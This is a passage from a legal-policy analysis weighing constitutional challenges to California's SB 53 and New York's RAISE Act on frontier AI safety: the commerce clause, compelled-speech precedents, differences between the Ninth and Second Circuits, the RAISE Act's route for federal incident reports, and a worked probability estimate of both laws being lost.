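xAI made two arguments of this kind against Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It said that the law regulated conduct outside the state, because it applied to any system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it. It also said that the law failed the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

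The first argument became much harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, and farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork sold there. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' case because large effects on business in other states don't by themselves make a law invalid. The justices disagreed about how to apply *Pike*, so the balancing argument remains available.

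California and New York could reply that their laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and that a catastrophe caused by a model could kill their own residents wherever the developer trained it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, complained at a December panel about companies having to follow different rules in each state. New York's copying from SB 53 helps both states answer that complaint. A developer can meet most of its duties under both laws with one framework, so the second law adds fairly little to the burden.

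The RAISE Act is slightly less vulnerable than SB 53 to the objection that it regulates conduct outside the state, because only the RAISE Act is limited to models with a link to the state. A developer that built a model elsewhere and never offered it in California would have a stronger objection to SB 53, although a court might read that law narrowly instead of striking it down.

### The compelled speech objection

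The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech, and a developer could argue that a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk does so. The executive order directs officials to identify state laws that unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information.

States usually defend disclosure laws with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" arrangements to mention that clients might still owe costs. A state can generally require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed that defence. The Court ruled against a California law that made certain pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded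 services, including abortion, because the notices were not about the centres' own services and the subject was controversial.

Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, pose a greater risk to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risk of exposing children to harmful material, because the state was making them give opinions on that risk.

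A frontier framework resembles both kinds of report because it describes a company's policies and involves judgements about risk. California could reply that the court in those cases was concerned with companies' views on controversial *speech*, while a framework covers matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and the security of model weights. How a company tests its own product is also closer to the facts about a service in *Zauderer*. These are good answers, but the precedents still give a challenger a credible case.

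The duty to comply with a framework is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish it, because doing what a document requires is not speech. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, a developer might still have to write a framework and follow it. The state would then need a subpoena or a whistleblower to learn what the framework said.

### Two circuits

New York is in the Second Circuit, so a Ninth Circuit decision against SB 53 would not bind federal judges there. An order stopping California's Attorney General from enforcing SB 53 would also not stop New York's Attorney General from enforcing the RAISE Act.

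The Second Circuit may also be more receptive to disclosure laws. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury. It applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test even though the state aimed to protect health and the environment rather than correct misleading advertising. A safety framework involves more judgement than a mercury label, so the case helps New York but doesn't settle the question.

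Three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled against California in *X Corp.*, Governor Hochul signed a similar New York law requiring social media companies to report on their moderation policies. X sued over that law too, so being outside the Ninth Circuit gives New York's laws only limited protection. A developer that had won in California could make the same arguments in New York, where judges would read the first decision even though they would not have to follow it.

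If the two circuits disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the case. If the Court ruled broadly that states may not require such frameworks, the duty would end in both states. New York's law might still matter in the meantime, because an appeal to the Supreme Court can take years and developers would keep releasing models.

### When New York can accept federal incident reports

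New York's law already has a way for developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's. Section 1422(8) of the New York State Senate's text lets DIGIT designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. Under section 1422(9), a developer can then tell DIGIT that it will follow the federal standard. It must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal officials, and failing to meet the federal standard violates the New York act. Section 1422(10) requires DIGIT to revoke the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

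A developer that does all this satisfies only subdivision 3 of section 1422, which covers critical safety incidents. Section 1421 requires it to write and comply with a framework, and the federal route does not affect that duty. If the company in the biological weapons example reports every incident to a federal agency under a designated standard but releases its model after the failed expert test, it has still broken its framework in New York. It must also keep sending summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

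The clause could give New York more information. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. If Congress passed that definition and left New York's clause in place, DIGIT could designate the federal standard. Developers who chose to use it would then have to send DIGIT reports of harmless losses of control that New York's own definition excludes.

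### How much the insurance is worth

The value of a second law as a backup depends on how much of the risk to the two laws is shared. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance over five years that Congress or the Supreme Court ends both laws. If that doesn't happen, each law has an independent 15% chance of being lost for a reason local to its state. The chance of ending up with no law is then 23.5% with California's law alone and about 12% with both.

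Most of the remaining risk is the 10% that the two laws share, which more state laws like them would not reduce. The RAISE Act would still apply if California repealed or neglected SB 53 or a court there ruled against it, and for a time if SB 53 lost in the Ninth Circuit. But Congress could displace both laws, or a Supreme Court ruling could apply to both.

It would also replace only part of what California lost, because New York's law does not hold a developer to a promise to stop *training* a model if the training takes place outside the state.
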